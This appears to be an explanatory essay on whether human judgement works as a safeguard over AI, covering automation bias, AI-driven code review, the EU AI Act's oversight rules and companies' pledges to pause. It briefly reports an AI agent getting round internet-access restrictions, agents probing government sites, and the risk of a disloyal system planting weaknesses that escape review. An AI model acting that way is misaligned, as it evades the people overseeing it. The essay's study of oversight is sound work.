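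A more drastic limit is to build systems that don't act at all. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Part of this limit is easy to check, because an engineer can see whether a system is connected to email, money or machinery. However, a user could build an agent from the system by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal and carries out the answer. Even without such a program, a person who follows every recommendation gives the system much the same influence as if it could act by itself.

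## Which decisions should people keep, and does human judgement work as a safeguard?

Someone who approves whatever an AI system recommends still makes the decision on paper, but her involvement does not change the outcome. Anyone defending human judgement therefore has to show that some decisions should stay with people, and that those people will judge for themselves.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

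Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions, and he was startled by how quickly they confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep some decisions even if computers can make them.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated that he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a human being. In the best-known passage of his book, quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he accepts that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may sometimes get them right, but says they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no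 human being should be willing to accept". In a longer extract, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he adds that nobody should yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody yet knows how to make them wise.

Building a wise computer would settle the point about wisdom, but perhaps not the point about bases. Suppose a program works out prison sentences from defendants' postcodes and shoe sizes, and happens to match what a careful judge would decide. A defendant may get the right sentence without getting a reason he could accept or dispute. Weizenbaum had complained in 1972 that when no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. Still, "always and necessarily" goes too far, because a program that fines people for late tax returns by comparing the filing date with the deadline uses the same basis as a human official.

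Weizenbaum separated deciding, which is calculation, from choosing, which depends on judgement and can take account of emotion, according to Just Tech's short entry on his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he would have kept from computers, partly because nobody can understand large AI programs. He did think people could understand even a huge program if it modelled a robust theory, according to a remark that Berry quotes, but nobody has such a theory of what a large language model has learned.

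John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review called *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He agreed that there were things computers shouldn't do, but only because nobody should do them. Weizenbaum had reported that McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". McCarthy stood by this in the review, provided that "tell" meant "eventually tell".

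Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued most directly about psychotherapy. Weizenbaum compared a machine that cured patients to a lobotomy, which also "cures" some disorders. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, as he thought many surgeons see the people they operate on. In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976), McCarthy answered that a lobotomy doesn't cure anyone if it destroys part of their personality. He asked whether a psychiatric program would still be immoral if researchers tested its benefits and side effects as they test medicines, though he considered work on one premature and had no candidate to support. He also disputed that computers must remain alien, since people who are deaf and blind learn about the world very differently from others and still come to see it in much the same way.

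That comparison is weak because deaf and blind people have human brains and grow up among other people. The question about testing is harder for Weizenbaum to answer. A trial could measure whether patients think less of themselves, but it would probably miss his larger worry, a slow change in how a whole culture thinks about people.

McCarthy also asked how a graduate student could tell in advance which research Weizenbaum would call obscene. The commentator Stephen Downes reports that Weizenbaum gave two criteria for rejecting research: that it ought to disgust every civilised person, or that it clearly has irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Downes understandably finds this part of the argument weaker. People differ about what is disgusting, and Weizenbaum's own example of the second criterion, speech recognition, now lets people who can't type write letters. But he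 also foresaw that governments might use it to sort through telephone calls. Irreversibility seems a poor reason to ban a whole technology, but a much better one to keep a person involved in a particular decision.

### Deciding as a way of forming goals

People may have reason to keep some decisions even if a machine is wise and can explain itself. Ana may form some of her goals only while viewing flats, for example when she finds that street noise bothers her more than she expected. If her assistant picked a flat based on her past preferences, it would miss any such goals and learn nothing new about her for next time.

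Courts do something similar for a whole society. In a famous example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule bans vehicles from a park. A judge deciding whether it covers a child's electric scooter must partly settle what the rule is for. A program trained on earlier cases could predict the ruling, but those cases may not contain an answer. If programs made all such rulings, later programs would learn from the rulings of earlier ones, and people would contribute less and less to the goals the programs were supposed to serve. On this argument, people form some of their wants through the effort of working out what they want, which Minsky expected them to avoid.

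The argument doesn't cover decisions in which the goal is already clear, such as those involved in calculating a payroll, because people don't discover new values by making them. People can also form goals by living with a decision that somebody else made, as children do. And not every goal that people form by deciding deserves much respect, because a choice can depend on the question's wording, as it did with the safe bet and the long shot. People should therefore keep far fewer than all decisions, but enough of those about unsettled matters to go on working out what they want.

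### Making, approving, stopping and reviewing

"Human oversight" can describe several arrangements that make different demands on people:

| What the person does | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the decision | Enough to compare the options | The facts and the full range of options | To choose any option |
| Approves it | Enough to examine each proposal before anything happens | The proposal, the reasons for it and the alternatives | To refuse without being punished for the delay |
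| Can stop it | Constant attention, and a reaction faster than the harm | A live view of the system and an idea of what looks abnormal | To interrupt at once, with a switch that works |
| Reviews it afterwards | Less urgent, and a sample may do | A record that the system can't alter | To reverse the result, compensate people or withdraw the system |

If Ana decides which flat to rent, the assistant may collect listings, but she chooses among them. If she only approves its choice, the assistant brings her one lease. She can refuse that lease, but she doesn't see the flats the assistant rejected, so it has a lot of influence over where she lives even if she reads every word. A stop button would help her little because the assistant can sign a lease in less than a second. Reviewing the lease a week later protects her if she can still cancel it.

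A person can act as a safeguard only with both the authority to intervene and the time and information to do so. A clerk with two minutes per case can't re-examine a benefit claim, even if the rules allow her to. An engineer with plenty of time and information can't stop a system if only her manager may switch it off. The person's accuracy matters too, since there is less reason for a machine to defer to people who often judge wrongly.

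### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automatic aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that the instruments showed, people with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without it.

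Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated only 20 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

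A more reliable system can be harder to supervise because its errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who has approved a thousand good proposals in a row is in a similar position when a bad one arrives.

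Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people can't perform the oversight that most of them call for. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift blame from the agencies and companies responsible to the staff who use the algorithms. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review the case. Putting the burden of proof on the agency is sensible, though the evidence for a new system may not exist until somebody has tried it.

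The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They combined 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people alone, by 0.64. The average conceals a large difference:

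| Which was better alone | Effect of combining them, compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| The person | +0.46 |
| The AI system | −0.54 |

This may be because people who are better at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. But the experiments, which dated from 2020 to 2023, measured average performance at tasks such as spotting fake reviews, not whether a person could stop a system that was trying to do harm.

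### What happens when the work arrives faster?

Laboratory studies usually give people a fixed amount of work to check, but in a workplace AI can also increase that amount. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting.

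By April 2026, AI wrote about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The total had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people acting as reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each of them had about twice as many to handle. The typical change had also become longer. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
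| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews were therefore the kind that leaves the least evidence of thought, though reviewers may still have read the code carefully before approving it.

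Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that the company accepted slipped from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after AI-written changes went in, the developers who submitted them were no more likely to start fixing bugs than to start adding features.

He and colleagues warn that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality once the review that produces it has become more lenient or automatic, and that their other measures miss some defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the human reviews that disappeared had caught little. They are even less useful for judging review as a safeguard against a disloyal system, because engineers reverse a change when they notice that something has gone wrong, and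 they would have no reason to reverse a planted weakness that nobody had found.

One company can't show how common this is, and it was an unusually enthusiastic user of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between review rates for AI and other pull requests. The gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect more about who was using AI than about how reviewers treated the code. The review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents, fell below 30 per cent, but colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code over time.

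Studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on whether AI involvement reduces scrutiny of code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most of people's AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the relevant code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work by humans alone. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments than changes from humans, even though reviewers accepted the agents' changes faster on average.

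An organisation can use automatic monitors to flag suspicious cases so that people examine only those. Großmann accepts that this improves detection but points out that it is hard to scale. It also makes the reviewers depend on the monitor, since they never see the cases it misses.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and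 authority.

In most cases the law doesn't require a person to make or approve each decision. But when a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. Awareness is a limited remedy, since training didn't protect the radiologists from the bias. The Article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide a trained person and a working stop button without showing that they catch any errors.

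The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

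### Can the people who delegate restrain themselves?

Oversight also depends on the organisations that build and use AI. A company may intend to stop if its system becomes dangerous, then find a reason to continue when that happens. Ulysses expected the same problem with the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax and ignore his orders to release him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain precommitment, which means acting now to make yourself more likely to carry out a later decision. For Elster, the earlier act has to change something in the outside world, so a resolution alone doesn't count.

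Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By Elster's test, the old pledge was closer to a resolution than to a binding constraint, because Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone else's consent, although breaking it might have hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat.

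Competition makes such a pledge hard to keep. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are two companies, and each one that pauses makes the world safer by an amount worth 3 to both. A company that pauses alone also loses 5 to its rival. If both pause, each gains 6. If only one pauses, it loses 2 and its rival gains 8. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would rather pause together than have neither pause.

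Yet companies did pause later that year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes this pause to an agent that got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead connects it with agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

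These pauses show that a company can stop without a binding promise, but they followed incidents, when another failure might have seriously damaged the company itself. In the example above, a company would pause alone if pausing were worth more than 5 to it. Such restraint comes too late for anyone harmed by the first incident, and it may not last once the company feels safe again. These are reasons to make a binding promise before an incident happens.

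On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could hold a company to its commitments, as Ulysses' crew kept him tied to the mast, but only if it had the power to publish its findings or prevent a release. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. After the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in early October. It is too soon to know whether any of these measures will hold a company to a costly limit.

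A company's self-imposed limits are more likely to last if outsiders can see a breach, if someone other than the company decides when to lift them, and if rivals accept the same limits. But a company that gives up the power to change a rule may be unable to fix a bad one, which is a danger when the technology changes within months. An agreement among rivals may also serve purposes other than self-restraint. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more sceptical about treating constitutions as self-binding, because the people who write them are often trying to bind others.

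### Are human judges any better?

Someone could reply that human judgement is no more transparent than a machine's. A judge may be as wrong about why she refused bail as the shoppers were about why they chose their stockings. And if the machine is more accurate, keeping the judge will harm people.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City bail records to estimate the effect of releasing defendants according to an algorithm's predictions. Doing so could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. These figures come from simulations, and the records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also care about things the algorithm didn't count, such as whether a defendant has a family to support. Kleinberg and colleagues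 checked several such possibilities and still found large gains. Even if the true gains were half as large, keeping the judge's present role would lead to avoidable crime or detention.

An opaque judge still differs from an opaque program. The judge gives public reasons that an appeal court can reject, even if they don't describe what went on in her head. A program's peculiarities may also affect every courtroom that uses it, rather than just one judge's. But these differences are reasons to demand appeals, published grounds and a variety of systems, all of which a court could provide while using an algorithm.

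People can also keep the part of a task where they add most. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sorted the breast scans of about half of 106,000 women by risk, so that most scans went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice of two readers for every scan, and cut reading work by 44 per cent. Radiologists still made the final decisions. Giving every scan more human attention would have taken more of their time and probably found fewer cancers.

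Average accuracy can also understate how useful a human reviewer is. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 decisions, two of which would be disasters that do 1,000 units of harm each. A person has to approve every decision, and she wrongly blocks 100 good ones, which does 1 unit of harm each time. She makes the results less accurate, but she reduces the total harm if she has more than a 5 per cent chance of stopping each disaster. She will fall short of that if she approves everything after the first week, and the only way to find out may be to mix some deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones.

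Some decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to approve them. A driver can't approve each use of automatic emergency braking, because the car would crash before she decided. People can still decide which cars may have the system, and recall cars that start braking for no reason.
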